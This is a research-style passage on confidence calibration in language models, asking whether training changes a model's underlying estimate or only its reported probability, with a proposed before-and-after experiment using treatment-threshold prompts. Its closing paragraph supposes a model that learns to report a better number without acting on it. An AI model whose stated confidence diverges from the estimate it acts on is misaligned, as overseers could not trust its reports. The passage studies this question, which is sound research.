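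Training could also change the estimate itself. The reward in these experiments applies to the whole reply, so it affects the model's reasoning as well as the final number. A model that has seen thousands of questions with missing paragraphs may learn to check whether the evidence is complete. Its new doubts could then be as much its own as the doubts a doctor learns from her mistakes.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports the idea of a separate skill. It describes a predictor trained on the right and wrong answers of many language models. The predictor was no worse at judging other models' answers than its own, and it did better than predictors trained only on their own answers. The paper concludes that models have "little self-knowledge" for this purpose. If so, a trained model's confidence may be a general judgment of which answers tend to be wrong, made without special access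 to its own state.

A credence that a patient has diabetes is about the patient, and a doctor can form one without observing her own mind. Self-knowledge matters more when the number is meant to describe the model. *Position* (2026) treats calibration as this kind of self-description. Before answering a question, the model predicts how often its answers will be right, and a proper scoring rule compares the prediction with its results over repeated runs. A model could learn to do this well by keeping track of which kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

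Comparing the model's choices before and after training could help show what training changed. Suppose training lowers the stated probability of diabetes from 95% to 70% for a group of patients. An experimenter can use Smolin and Wilder's prompts, which set the probability above which the model should recommend treatment. If the model's recommendations fit 70% both before and after training, training brought the report into line with an estimate the model was already using. If they shift from fitting 95% to fitting 70%, the estimate itself changed. If they still fit 95% after training, the model has learned to report a better number without acting on it.
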